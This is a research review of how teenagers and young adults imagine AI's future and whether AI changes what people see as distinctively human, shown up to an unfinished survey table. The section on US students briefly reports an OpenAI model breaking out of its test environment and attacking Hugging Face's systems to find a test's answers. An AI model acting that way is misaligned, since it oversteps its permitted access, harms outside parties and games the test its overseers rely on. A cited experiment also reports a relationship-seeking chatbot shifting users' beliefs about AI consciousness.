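Young people seldom mention superintelligence when they describe the future in their own words. They write about jobs, housework, school, friends and whether a picture is real. Many welcome one use of AI but dread another. Essays and discussions with a few dozen people can't show how common a view is, but they reveal reasons that a poll's answer options miss. For example, a group of US students supported an AI pause, but the pause they had in mind would have let companies keep training more powerful models.

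### A summer day in 2035 or 2040

The most detailed study, *Young people's technological images of the future* (Rasa and Laherto, 2022), analysed 58 essays by 57 upper-secondary students from the Helsinki region of Finland. The students wrote them in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, under the title "A typical summer day in 2035" or "A typical summer day in 2040". They were asked what kind of general and technological environment they would like to live in. Suggested topics included their own lives, their communities' problems, new opportunities and the objects around them. At the end, students completed sentences that began "my dream is", "my ideal world is/has" and "my biggest fears and concerns are".

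Rasa and Laherto used thematic analysis. They marked every passage about technology, 385 in all and usually one to five sentences long. They coded each one for the technology involved, the part of life it affected and whether the writer presented the effect as good, bad or neutral. For example, they coded a remark about greener air travel as transport technology affecting the environment, and a description of casual commuting between Finland and Italy as transport technology affecting mobility. They drew the categories from the essays and revised them over several rounds of reading.

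They classed 244 passages (63%) as positive, 55 (14%) as negative and 86 (22%) as neutral. The balance varied a great deal with the subject:

| What technology affects | Passages | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 52 | 92% | 2% |
| Work and the job market | 44 | 50% | 27% |
| Equality, rights and social divisions | 24 | 50% | 38% |
| The writer's own career | 18 | 89% | 11% |
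| Privacy and cybersecurity | 17 | 24% | 53% |
| Too much technology in life | 16 | 19% | 50% |
| Catastrophes and major risks | 14 | 7% | 71% |

Most students imagined better versions of things they already knew, such as phones, cars and household machines. One student, given the pseudonym Andre, looked forward to a life in which "everything that is 'unpleasant' is handled by artificial intelligence". Only 24 passages dealt with AI by name, mostly as a helper, and 17 of them were positive and one was negative. Students were much more divided about automation and robotics, including machines that did other people's jobs. Of the 38 passages on that topic, 15 were positive and 12 were negative.

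Some students did write about superhuman AI. One, called Violet, imagined an AI with endless uses, in a future that also had fusion power and cures for deadly diseases. Another wrote a very short essay about living in a Mars colony ruled by an AI, though the researchers suspected the student was not serious. The researchers also mention occasional fears of an AI catastrophe, but only 14 of the 385 passages concerned catastrophes or major risks of any kind, including nuclear war. Similarly, only about 2% of Pew's teenagers called AI a threat in their written answers.

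The students generally liked particular inventions better than broad trends. Of the 25 passages about smart homes, 88% were positive and none was negative. A student can easily believe both that a robot cleaning their flat would save time and that robots throughout the economy may put people out of work. A poll question about "AI" leaves each respondent to decide which of these to picture. Pew's teenagers may have been more hopeful about AI's effect on themselves than on society partly because they pictured something like the cleaning robot when asked about themselves and unemployment when asked about society.

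### How the instructions shaped the essays

The students had to describe a future they would like, so the 63% does not measure their optimism, as Rasa and Laherto note. They find it more striking that so many worries appeared anyway, with 34 of the 58 essays including at least one negative effect of technology.

The ratio of good to bad in what the students wrote is weak evidence of how hopeful they were, because the instructions invited both. They asked about the problems that communities would face and ended by asking for the writer's biggest fears. The researchers evidently coded some of the replies about fears along with the essays. For example, a student called Brian wrote that "the biggest fear" was that "we might lose our humanity" as technology advanced, which reads like an answer to the prompt at the end of the exercise.

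The details are more informative because the instructions did not supply them. A student called Nina invented "the big data leak of 2037", from which her society was still recovering. Aurora imagined devices that people control with their thoughts, and a society split between those who see no danger in them and those who oppose them completely. Other students described very similar technology as just a convenient way to operate a computer.

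Italian researchers gave almost the same task to 223 students aged 17 to 19, who were taking science orientation courses at the University of Bologna between 2018 and 2021. *Making sense of youth futures narratives* (2022) focuses more on how the students reasoned than on which technologies they mentioned. The researchers called a student's attitude "polarization" if the essay took one side of a contrast, such as good and bad or natural and artificial, and "complexification" if it dealt with both sides. Sorting passages by theme did not separate the two attitudes, so the researchers searched for the contrasts directly.

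The Italian team was looking for polarised thinking because its earlier work had suggested it, so the essays are weaker evidence for it than if the pattern had turned up unexpectedly. The Italian sample, though larger, also shares a weakness with the Finnish one, because the writers in both countries had signed up for extra science courses. Students who dislike science are probably missing from both samples, and Rasa and Laherto expect students who take such courses to think better of science than others their age.

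### What teenagers post without being asked

*AI Is Turning Too Human* (Zhu, 2026) avoided the problem of leading instructions by studying posts on r/teenagers, a Reddit forum for teenagers. A keyword search found 12,324 posts about AI from January 2023 to July 2026, of which 11,083 had enough context to analyse. AI models proposed themes from a sample of 600 posts, researchers checked and refined the themes, and a model then assigned each post in the full collection to a main theme.

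The largest theme was everyday and social use, such as asking ChatGPT for dating advice, with 36.8% of the posts. AI and creativity came next with 14.1%, followed by schoolwork with 12.0%. The other five themes, each with less than 12%, were companionship, AI's human-like traits, authenticity, personal control and safety, and the future of jobs and human roles. The forum had more than 2.4 million posts in that period, so fewer than one in 1,500 was mainly about AI and people's future roles, even allowing for posts that the keyword search missed. Like the polls, this suggests that teenagers don't often think about the long-term future of AI.

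However, the odds that a post about AI would be mainly about the future rose by 29% a year. If the theme had started at 5% of AI posts, it would have reached about 11% after three and a half years. The odds for posts about authenticity rose faster, by 46% a year. Posts about AI seeming human fell as a share of AI posts, although the total number of AI posts grew from under 200 a month to over 400.

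In posts about authenticity, teenagers worried about mistaking fake pictures for real ones. They also worried that nobody would believe their work was their own, a problem that polls on misinformation overlook. One had spent hours writing an analysis, only for readers to dismiss it as AI, and asked, "How can I convince someone my writing is real?" Another was accused of cheating because an essay contained an em dash. For schoolwork and art, many accepted using AI to correct their grammar or provide a reference picture for a drawing, but objected to letting it do everything.

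Some posts about AI consciousness were probably jokes. One teenager who got an odd reply from ChatGPT complained that it "got mad at me" and wondered whether chatbots were becoming conscious. Zhu warns that such posts may not express literal beliefs. Tick-box answers don't show whether a respondent means them literally, which is another reason to doubt EduBirdie's finding that a quarter of Gen Z thinks AI is already conscious.

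Reddit doesn't verify its users' ages, and teenagers who post on a public forum may differ from those who only read it or never visit. The themes come from 600 posts written from 2023 to 2025, so the model had to put any new worry from 2026 under an existing theme or leave it out. A model may also mistake a teenager's sarcasm for sincerity. The collection ends before the warnings of September 2026, so it can't show whether they made extinction a more common subject.

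### Hope and fear in the same person

In Pew's survey, 34% of teenagers expected AI to be equally good and bad for society. That answer could come from someone with no opinion or someone with strong views both ways, and written accounts contain many examples of the latter. Natalie, a Helsinki student, thought technology had good and bad sides and added, "I cannot imagine a future where only one or the other would occur." A teenager quoted by Zhu called AI "INSANELY helpful" for studying but worried about its effects on employment, safety and the environment.

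Banas, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future* (2025), found a similar mixture among older students. The study examines how young adults cope with AI's growing role in their lives and in society. It draws on 30 statements by humanities students aged 19 to 27 at the Jagiellonian University in Krakow, Poland, supplemented by in-depth interviews. The statements combined fear, hope, optimism and pessimism in varying degrees, and the students gave both rational and emotional reasons for them.

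Humanities students have particular reasons for mixed feelings, since they are learning to write, translate and interpret texts, which chatbots also do. The Helsinki students, by contrast, had volunteered for a science course. It is hard to tell from these two groups whether studying science makes people more hopeful about AI, because they also differed in age, country and task, and the Finns wrote before most people had used a chatbot.

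A person can also have mixed feelings about a single use of AI. One teenager in Zhu's collection had repeatedly turned to chatbots for emotional support and felt "praised, empathized, and genuinely... appreciated", but concluded that it was "just artificial connection". If a pollster asked whether chatbots help with loneliness, this teenager could truthfully answer yes or no.

### When a class discusses AI that goes rogue

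Researchers have hardly ever interviewed young people about human-level AI or superintelligence. Recent studies tend to focus on a single use of AI. In seven workshops for *From Efficiency to Meaning* (2026), 23 adolescents aged 14 to 17 imagined how AI could help people manage their health. *Encountering Generative AI* (Kvietkute and Ness, 2026) examines what generative AI means for young adults' sense of self.

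The closest thing to an interview study of the larger question is an informal blog post, *how my students think about ai* (2026), by the pseudonymous dvd, who teaches courses related to global politics at a public university in the United States. The post reports discussions with dvd's students and also draws on a day-long workshop for a student organisation. Every student in the courses submitted written thoughts before class, and volunteers then spoke in the discussion. Few of these students had a technical background, but all had done assigned reading on AI and had almost finished a project with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

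The students broadly agreed that AI would not go rogue. They argued that an AI such as a chatbot does nothing until someone types a prompt, so it has no desires, no reason to resist being switched off and nothing to scheme for. They discussed a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up everything within reach, including human bodies. They replied that a system clever enough to do that would also know that nobody had wanted it. They accepted that people might misuse a powerful AI, but thought governments could control it much as they control nuclear and biological weapons.

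These are real arguments, and they resemble the views of the machine learning experts in Field's survey who saw future AI as a controllable tool. The argument about prompts is weak, however, because an agent may work for hours without further instructions once somebody has started it. Instrumental convergence also applies to any system with a task to finish, even one that wants nothing in the human sense. The reply about paperclips confuses understanding what people want with acting on it. A con artist, for example, understands his victims' wishes but acts against them. In an exchange with readers, dvd suggests that many students assume there are objective standards of right and wrong, which a sufficiently intelligent AI would recognise and follow. If intelligence and goals are independent, as Bostrom proposes, even a highly intelligent AI would not necessarily follow such standards.

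A real incident did little to change the students' minds. During a hacking test by OpenAI, a model broke out of its closed test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to look for the test's answers. The summer students, who had not heard of this before, found it unremarkable that a model told to hack had done so. They were right that OpenAI had told it to hack, but it was supposed to stay inside the test environment. The instructor spent little time on the case and admits that the explanation may have been poor.

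### Reasons that a poll would miss

The students supported a pause because they wanted companies to slow the *deployment* of AI, so that a would-be translator had time to choose another career and new lawyers could gain experience before AI took over entry-level work. Most thought the training of more capable models should continue, because they feared that someone would put an unreliable AI in charge of a nuclear power plant. Campaigners against superintelligence want roughly the reverse, because they regard the training of more powerful models as the main danger. When pressed, the students were also happy to stop training, but only to prevent job losses. Students like these might well have backed an immediate pause in the Future of Life Institute's poll without sharing the institute's reasons, so the percentage who support a pause can be misleading.

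The students were also suspicious of industry figures who warned of extinction. One said, "They wouldn't build it if they think it's going to kill everyone." Some suspected that talk of killer robots was meant to distract people from unemployment and the environmental damage done by data centres. Others thought companies wanted to avoid liability, and compared a company that blames "rogue" AI for harm to a carmaker that sells cars with faulty brakes and then blames "rogue cars". The Politico poll offered respondents a different cynical explanation, that AI leaders want their products to look powerful, so it would have missed the students' idea about liability.

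When the instructor asked them to assume that AI leaders sincerely feared extinction, the students concluded that this would be good news. They expected AI to ruin ordinary people's lives long before it could kill everyone. They doubted that chief executives would stop for ordinary people's sake, but thought they might if they expected to die too. A poll asking these students whether they were concerned about extinction would have shown little concern, and would have missed their hope that executives' fear of it might make them stop.

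The gloomiest predictions came from students who denied that AI was advancing quickly. They thought chatbots had been a mature technology for about three years, and many expected the AI bubble to burst soon. AI's recent results in mathematics and software show that they are wrong about the pace, and the instructor told them so. Despite their doubts about AI's progress, they expected it to take the jobs they were hoping for. Many said this was because employers are so keen to get rid of workers that they would accept worse results from a machine, even at a higher price. These students' fear of job losses reflected their view of employers, although surveys often treat such fear as a sign that people expect powerful AI.

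The post is one teacher's summary of a rough consensus, so it gives no counts and leaves out much of the disagreement. The students had heard lectures on AI from the person who would grade them, which may have influenced what they said. Another university teacher commented on the post that some students accepted the arguments for existential risk, though many were sceptical.

A survey of engineering students seems to show far more fear. *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025) reports that 664 students gave a mean estimate of 46.7% for "P(doom)", a common shorthand for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. The standard deviation was 28 points. Answers spread evenly between 0% and 100% would have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of about 29 points, so the students' answers were almost as scattered as numbers drawn at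 random. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a typical engineering student thinks. Without the students' reasons, we also can't know how many had in mind extinction and how many mass unemployment, which dvd's students feared much more.

### Agents, bystanders and victims

The Helsinki students mostly portrayed themselves as doing well. Sixteen of the 18 passages about the writer's own career were positive, while 12 of the 44 about the job market in general were negative. A student called Zelda wrote that robots had replaced people in many jobs that once required human contact, and that many people now worked in research and technology, "just like me". The people who do badly in these essays are usually others, such as waiters, manual workers or people with less education. This is partly because the task asked students to describe a life they would like, and few people would choose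 to be unemployed.

Many of the students expected jobs in science, design and programming to survive automation. That was a reasonable guess in 2019, but programming looks much less safe given what AI agents can now do.

Few students described themselves as people who could change the direction of technology. Damian came closest. In his essay, most jobs are automated, people live in their own virtual worlds, and he is a scientist "ready to change the world", though he sometimes misses the old days. Aurora also imagined success, but described it as knowing "what is expected of you". In most passages, new devices simply exist, and the writer doesn't say who decided to make them. In the few passages where someone has influence, it is the public, experts or the writer.

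People describing a typical day rarely explain the history of the things around them, so this silence doesn't prove that the students felt powerless. But it does raise a question about polls on banning superintelligence, which rest on the assumption that somebody can decide whether to build it. A respondent who thinks that technology arrives by itself can favour a ban without believing that the ban would work.

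The American students of 2026 were much more likely to see themselves as victims. At least a plurality agreed that AI would take the jobs they hoped for by the time they graduated, and many raised their hands when asked whether they would personally starve to death because of AI's economic effects. The instructor attributes some of this to their generation's habit of exaggeration. The students at the workshop, who had chosen to spend a day on AI, were more confident, seeing themselves as future Zuckerbergs and their classmates as a permanent underclass. Opinion polls also show young adults becoming gloomier about AI, but these accounts can't confirm that trend, because Finnish science volunteers and American politics students would probably have differed in any year.

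Even the pessimists thought that some people were worse off than they were. One student worried about young people who relied on AI too much, by which she meant children like her ten-year-old cousin. In her view, university students had got through most of their schooling without AI, so they could see it as a shortcut for work they already knew how to do, while the ten-year-olds would never learn mathematics.

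For younger teenagers, the people with power are often the adults around them. One of Zhu's posters objected when a teacher put their photograph into an AI image generator and planned to display the result. "I can't do anything about it," the student wrote, because the teacher had authority over them. Another wanted advice on how to stop their parents from putting family photos and personal problems into AI. Pollsters ask teenagers whether governments or companies should control AI, but that question doesn't cover how teachers and parents use it.

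### An archive and a single character

Some projects invite young people to express themselves but don't try to sample or measure their views. In 2026, AI4ALL, a US non-profit that runs educational programmes about AI, and the All Tomorrows Institute used a $300,000 foundation grant to launch a public archive. It opened with 15 works by young adults across the country, including essays, poems, films and audio stories. AI4ALL's *What Does the First Generation to Grow Up Alongside AI Think* lists recurring themes, such as what remains uniquely human, who is accountable when AI causes harm and whether technology recognises the value of people's work. One contributor asks whether creativity still has meaning once AI takes part in it, and another approaches AI through the experience of immigration.

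AI4ALL contrasts the archive with polling. Its contributors wanted to make something about AI, and people who find the subject dull had no reason to take part. With only 15 works, a "recurring" theme may come from just three or four people. The archive is best used to suggest questions that researchers could put to a representative sample, such as whether young people feel that AI devalues work they have already done.

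*Students' response to AI vs humanity moves millions* (Chen and Chen, 2026) reports that Yu Yaxuan, a Chinese language teacher in Shenzhen, China, asked her high school students which single Chinese character they would choose to prove that they were not an AI. She collected 54 answers, and her video of the class discussion drew 6.7 million views.

Ten pupils chose the word "hatred", which they saw as an extreme and sincere human feeling that mixes contradictory emotions. Others chose "mother", "pain", "regret", "doubt" or "love". One pupil picked "urgent", because patients keep checking for test results they know will take 30 minutes. Another picked "slow", because people want to slow down with those they care about. The pupil who chose "limit" wrote, "AI is infinite, but everything about me is finite". A student named Wang was not worried about being replaced and explained, "I shape purpose,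 while AI is shaped by purpose."

In the reported answers, pupils hardly ever named a skill. They wrote about having parents, feeling pain, running out of time and caring about particular people, none of which depends on being cleverer than a machine. Someone who thinks these things make them human could accept that superintelligence is coming without feeling any less human. That might be harder for someone who takes pride in being good at mathematics.

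The exercise can't show how many Chinese teenagers think this way. The pupils were answering a literature teacher who wanted to encourage introspection, so a thoughtful or surprising character was likely to please her. The journalists then picked the answers that made the best story. A chatbot could also write any of these characters with a moving explanation, so none of them would prove that the writer was human. Yu's question assumed that humans have something an AI lacks, and a pupil who doubted that could only have said so by refusing to answer.

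## Does AI change what people think is distinctively human?

Yu's pupils in Shenzhen took it for granted that humans have something an AI lacks. Psychologists call this belief perceived human uniqueness. The term covers how different people think humans and machines are, and how much they value the traits that distinguish them. In recent studies, teenagers who use AI more see a smaller difference between humans and AI. People who have just read about AI's progress put more weight on traits such as love and morality, which they think machines lack. These findings are compatible, because someone can think the differences are shrinking and care more about those that remain.

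### Teenagers' ratings of humans and AI

*Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents* (Pan, Xu and Ward, 2025) reports a survey of 487 people aged 13 to 19, conducted in October and November 2024. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how far a human can "plan and do things on purpose" (agency) and how far a human can feel emotions, sensations and drives (experience), and they rated AI in the same way. The uniqueness score is the human rating minus the AI rating.

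| Capacity | Humans, average | AI, average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 8.41 | 4.63 | 3.78 |
| Experience | 8.69 | 2.71 | 5.98 |

Most teenagers thought feelings separated humans from AI more than planning did. At least half gave humans the full ten points for the ability to feel, and at least half gave AI no more than one.

The researchers measured AI use with seven questions, answered on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). These covered much more than chatbots, including how often respondents unlocked a device with their face, voice or fingerprint. Another 15 questions measured anthropomorphism, the general tendency to attribute human traits to non-human things, not just to AI. They included "To what extent does the wind have intentions?"

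| Difference between respondents | Change in agency gap | Change in experience gap |
|---|---|---|
| One point more AI use (scale of 1 to 5) | −0.61 | −0.79 |
| One point more anthropomorphism (scale of 0 to 10) | −0.92 | −1.23 |
| One year older | −0.31 | −0.24 |

Teenagers who used AI more rated it higher on both capacities but rated humans about the same as other teenagers did. The gap between their ratings of human and AI agency was about 2.0 points smaller for each standard deviation increase in anthropomorphism, compared with 0.6 points for AI use.

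Older teenagers also saw a smaller gap, but this was because they rated humans lower than younger teenagers did, while rating AI about the same. The agency gap was almost two points smaller at age 19 than at 13, although AI use hardly varied with age. Pan and colleagues suggest that older teenagers may be under more stress or more aware of human failings. Belief in human uniqueness can therefore weaken because people think less of humans, even if their view of AI hardly changes.

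### Why the correlation can't show that AI use changes the belief

Using AI may lead teenagers to see more of a mind in it, teenagers who already think it has a mind may enjoy using it more, or something else, such as loneliness, may encourage both. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell these possibilities apart, because they measured everything only once.

They also tested a model in which AI use raises anthropomorphism, which then lowers perceived uniqueness. The published correlations imply that one extra point of AI use goes with about 0.62 extra points of anthropomorphism. Multiplying 0.62 by 0.92, the association between anthropomorphism and the agency gap, gives 0.57, which is nearly the whole association of 0.61 between AI use and the agency gap. This model fits the data very well, but so would one in which anthropomorphism comes first and makes teenagers both keener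 on AI and less convinced that humans are special. Both models predict that AI use and perceived uniqueness are unrelated among teenagers who are equally anthropomorphic, and the fit tests only that prediction. The second model is arguably more plausible, since unlocking a phone with a fingerprint seems unlikely to make anyone think that the wind has intentions.

Careless answers could produce the same pattern. A respondent who chose the middle of every scale would score above average on AI use, anthropomorphism and both ratings of AI, and below average on both ratings of humans. A few dozen such people would be enough to create some of the association with anthropomorphism. The paper mentions no check for inattention.

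In an experiment, researchers decide which AI each participant uses, so participants' existing beliefs can't determine their exposure. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. Repeated exposure to the relationship-seeking version raised the belief that AI really is conscious by about five percentage points, while a single exposure had no clear effect. Most participants still thought AI was not conscious. This is good evidence that some AI systems can change what people believe about machines, but it doesn't show that ordinary AI use does so.

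### The "AI effect", step by step

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford University, noticed that people often reacted to AI milestones by talking about what AI still couldn't do. They ran five studies with 5,111 participants in total to find out whether news of AI's progress changes people's idea of what it means to be human. Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023) describes the main steps:

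1. They listed 20 human attributes. They thought that AI shared ten of these, including using language, using logic and remembering things. They thought the other ten were distinctive to humans: having culture, beliefs, a sense of humour, desires, a personality and relationships, being moral, being spiritual, feeling happy and feeling love.
2. They asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each one. People rated humans higher on all 20, by a little on the shared attributes and by a lot on the distinctive ones.
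3. They divided about 800 people into two groups. One read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other read about the remarkable attributes of trees.
4. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human.

People who had read about AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human than people who had read about trees did. Santoro and Monin call this the "AI effect". Reading about AI didn't lower ratings of logic, language and the other attributes humans share with AI, although the researchers had also expected that.

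Further experiments tested other explanations, such as that participants had guessed what the researchers wanted or that thinking about any humanlike thing would have the same effect. In one experiment, the researchers mentioned only that AI was improving, and the effect still appeared.

Neither Simmons nor the researchers' summary for SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, gives the size of the effect, and it could be small. With about 400 people in each group, a difference of roughly 0.14 standard deviations would be statistically significant (1.96 × √(2/400)). If the effect were that small, a randomly chosen reader of the AI article would have about a 54% chance of rating the distinctive attributes higher than a randomly chosen reader of the tree article, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Statistical significance therefore doesn't show that many people have changed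 their idea of humanity.

The participants also read these articles before ChatGPT became widely known. Monin thinks the effect has probably grown since then, but the SPSP summary raises the possibility that people who use AI every day no longer feel threatened by it. A new study would also need a new list of traits, because someone who chats with an AI companion every evening might well say that it has a personality and a sense of humour, and no longer consider those traits distinctively human.

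*Moving the Goal Posts*, a preprint about art, found a similar effect on how people judge human work. In an online experiment, some participants evaluated an AI-made sculpture before a human-made one, while others saw only human-made sculptures. The first group then gave more weight to criteria that apply less well to AI. The researchers found the same shift in Reddit art forums and professional reviews after ChatGPT's release, although art criticism may have changed for other reasons.

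### Results that point the other way

Santoro and Monin found that people didn't downgrade the abilities they share with AI, but *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that people did downgrade them. Its three experiments involved 920 people in China, whose average age was about 28 to 30. In the first two, some participants read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, and others read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner still had very little. Both groups then rated abilities such as planning, communication and thought on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). In the third, everyone read about progress in robotics, and then read either that robots now have agency similar to that of humans or that the two remain fundamentally different.

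The effect size in the table is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. The figures for experiments 2 and 3 are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Experiment | Groups compared | Average rating of agency | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (240 people) | Capable robots v. no text | 4.65 v. 5.01 | 0.46 |
| 1 (240 people) | Capable robots v. limited robots | 4.65 v. 5.20 | 0.59 |
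| 2 (350 people) | Capable robots v. limited robots | 4.85 v. 5.27 | 0.48 |
| 3 (330 people) | Similar to humans v. fundamentally different | 4.63 v. 4.84 | 0.23 |

Most of these effects are moderate, but they are hard to interpret because the scale combines a judgment about humans with one about robots. Someone who thinks planning is vital to being human may decide, after reading about ChatGPT, that it is vital to robots too. Their rating should then move towards the robot end even though their idea of humanity hasn't changed. Santoro and Monin asked only about humans, so the two results may not conflict. Every group's average also stayed above the midpoint of 4, so people still considered agency more essential for humans than for robots.

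Xu and colleagues offer a different explanation. They point out that earlier studies used abilities such as computation and detecting sounds, which people have long shared with machines and may never have considered central to being human. That is plausible for computation, but Santoro and Monin's list also included language and logic, which philosophers have treated as marks of humanity for centuries.

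In the second and third experiments, the researchers also asked about the capacity to feel. Its importance didn't change, whereas Santoro and Monin had found that traits such as feeling love became more important. But its average rating was already between 6.1 and 6.2 out of 7 in all groups, which left little room for an increase.

AI can also make actual people seem less human. In experiments in *AI-induced dehumanization*, participants who encountered AI with social and emotional abilities attributed more of a human mind to it, and then judged people to be less human, closer to the level of the machine. The researchers link this to worse treatment of employees. According to PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*, one experiment used a dancing robot that seemed to show emotion. Seeing it dance made participants think less of people when its other abilities were comparable to a person's,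 but the effect reversed when the researchers described it as having superhuman abilities such as X-ray vision.

If this also held for intelligence, a superintelligent machine might threaten people's view of each other less than a friendly chatbot at about their own level. But X-ray vision is very different from superhuman reasoning, and a superintelligence could presumably be friendly too.

### What invited experts expect, and what the public expects

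People could also think differently about being human because AI changes human abilities. *Being Human in 2035* (Anderson and Rainie, 2025), produced for Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, asked technology experts how life with advanced AI would affect 12 human capacities and behaviours by 2035. Between December 2024 and February 2025, 301 experts answered at least one of the questions.

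They expected mostly negative change in nine:

- social and emotional intelligence
- the capacity and willingness to think deeply about complex concepts
- trust in shared values and norms
- confidence in one's own abilities
- empathy and moral judgment
- mental well-being
- the sense of agency
- the sense of identity and purpose
- metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking.

More experts expected mostly positive than mostly negative change in the other three: curiosity and the capacity to learn, decision-making and problem-solving, and innovative thinking and creativity. For deep thinking, 50% expected more harm than good, 21% more good than harm, 21% an even balance, and 7% little or no change.

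Of these experts, 61% expected deep or even revolutionary change in human capacities and behaviour. Asked about the "essence of being human", half expected changes for better and worse in about equal measure, 23% mostly for the worse and 16% mostly for the better. The experts expected empathy, moral judgment and social intelligence to decline. These overlap with morality and relationships, which Santoro and Monin's participants rated as more essential to being human after reading about AI.

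The percentages describe only the people who answered, not technology experts in general. Elon University calls the exercise a canvass because it invited more than 2,000 experts from its own database and counted whoever replied, at most about 15% of those invited. People with strong feelings about AI and humanity had more reason to reply. A margin of error would therefore be meaningless, as it would for Tegmark's web questionnaire. The canvass is more useful for the reasons in its nearly 200 essays than for its percentages.

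The US public is more pessimistic than these experts about creativity. In a June 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 53% of adults thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, and 16% thought it would make them better. Asked about forming meaningful relationships, 50% thought AI would make people worse at it and 5% thought it would make them better. Pew used a probability sample, so its results represent US adults. The experts may have been thinking of what a person can create with AI's help, while many of the public may have pictured someone who lets AI do the creating. Both could be right, since a student who uses an image generator may produce better posters while getting worse at coming up with ideas for them.

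In an earlier comparison, the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked a representative sample of US adults and a group of invited experts about AI's effects by 2040. In both groups, 46% expected the effect on relationships to be more negative than positive. The center's text says experts were more worried than the public about relationships, but its figures don't support this. The groups differed far more on inequality, where 70% of experts and 37% of the public expected mostly negative effects.

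### A questionnaire that found existential anxiety almost everywhere

Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) report in *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* that, of 300 people in Saudi Arabia, 96% had anxiety about death in connection with AI and 93% had anxiety about meaninglessness. These figures are very weak evidence that AI has shaken nearly everyone's sense of purpose.

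The researchers distributed an English-language form through social media and accepted anyone who answered, so the respondents don't represent the Saudi public. They took yes-or-no statements from a general questionnaire about existential anxiety, such as "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety", and added a phrase about recent AI development before each one. Some respondents probably answered the original statement and ignored the addition. No comparison group answered the statements without the added phrase, so we can't tell whether AI made any difference.

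The study's own results suggest that AI didn't cause much of this anxiety. The 143 respondents who were unaware of recent AI such as ChatGPT had an average anxiety score of 8.62 out of 13, and the 65 who had tried ChatGPT averaged 8.65. Recent AI is unlikely to have caused anxiety in people who hadn't heard of it.

The data may also contain an error. In the published table, 82% said no to "I know life has meaning", though the survey excluded anyone with a diagnosed mental disorder. If the yes and no columns were swapped by mistake, 82% actually said they know life has meaning and about 10% said they are often anxious about death, which sounds much more likely. The table isn't enough to prove a swap, but the answers listed in it give an average score of about 9.6, while the scores by awareness of AI give about 8.8, so at least one set of figures is wrong.

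### Moving the boundary or finding out where it was

Some writers think people defend human worth by redefining what is distinctively human whenever a machine achieves it. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro compares critics who call AI's work "mere mimicry" with Thomas Jefferson, who dismissed the poetry of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman, as imitation without creativity. Gilestro argues that in both cases, someone sees a performance that would normally count as proof of intelligence and changes the standard to exclude the performer. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the writer quotes a friend who says most people in 1995 would have thought today's AI had humanlike intelligence.

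Jefferson's example shows that the reasoning can be a cover for prejudice, but not that it is always wrong. Wheatley was a human being, which was ample evidence, apart from her poems, that she had a mind like Jefferson's. A language model's performance is most of the evidence we have about whether it has a mind, so it is reasonable to ask what produced that performance.

Alternatively, people may be learning what they valued all along. In *Summits and Goalposts*, the blogger gus1365199 compares AI's achievements to false summits, which look like the top of a mountain until the climber reaches them. Computers that could do nothing but play chess showed that strong chess doesn't require general intelligence. People had naturally assumed it did, because every strong player before then was an intelligent person. Anyone who stopped treating chess as proof of intelligence after that had learned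 something. Similarly, a teenager who gets kind and attentive conversation from a chatbot, but finds that something still seems to be missing, may conclude that friendship involves more than such conversation.

Both accounts predict the AI effect, so repeating Santoro and Monin's experiment wouldn't help decide between them. People didn't downgrade logic and language, which counts slightly against the idea of a moving boundary, since someone defending human worth would have good reason to downgrade abilities that AI now shares. Another, more mundane possibility is that reading about AI prompts people to compare humans with machines, so the differences come to mind more easily for a few minutes.

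Xu and colleagues tried to measure the defensive motive. They found that reading about capable robots increased what they call distinctiveness threat, and that this increase accounted for about a fifth of the change in their second experiment (0.08 of 0.42 points). But they measured threat by asking whether the differences between humans and machines were becoming flimsy or blurred. Someone who didn't feel threatened could agree with that after reading about ChatGPT, so the result is consistent with both learning and defensiveness.

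A better test would vary which trait the machines gain. Researchers could tell a random half of participants that AI now has a real sense of humour but no moral judgment, and tell the other half the reverse. If people are defending human worth, each half should say that the trait AI lacks is more essential to being human. If they are discovering what they value, both halves should give much the same answer. The psychologist Russell Poldrack, one of the experts in Anderson and Rainie's canvass, worries about an extreme shift in what people consider distinctively human, in which they come to see physical feats and violence as the core of humanity once machines have taken over thinking.

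Researchers could also ask people in advance what a machine would have to do to count as creative or as a friend, then return to the same people once a machine had done it. They could ask those who changed their standard to explain why, and check whether these people also applied the new standard to humans. Someone who decides that real art requires suffering, but still admires a cheerful painter's work, is probably protecting the boundary between humans and machines.

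## Brain chips, gene editing and mind uploading: attitudes to transhumanist change

Most people would refuse a brain chip that let them think faster, but most approve of a chip that lets a paralysed person move. Surveys in Croatia, Malaysia and the United States have found similar reluctance about many of the changes transhumanists hope for. Much of this reluctance is about enhancing healthy people rather than treating illness, but people also care how deeply a technology alters the body and who would control it.

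### Five offers to 500 Croatians

*Attitudes of Croatian Citizens Toward AI-Based Body Augmentation* (Brstilo Lovrić, Singbo and Zujić, 2026) reports a survey of 500 people in Croatia aged 15 and over. Respondents said how far they agreed with five statements about using AI on their own bodies. The researchers merged strong and partial agreement into one category, and strong and partial disagreement into another.

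| Dimension | What AI would make possible | Refuse | Undecided | Willing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Controlling devices by thought | 71.3% | 19.8% | 8.9% |
| Functional | Opening doors, paying and proving identity without contact | 73.1% | 17.7% | 9.3% |
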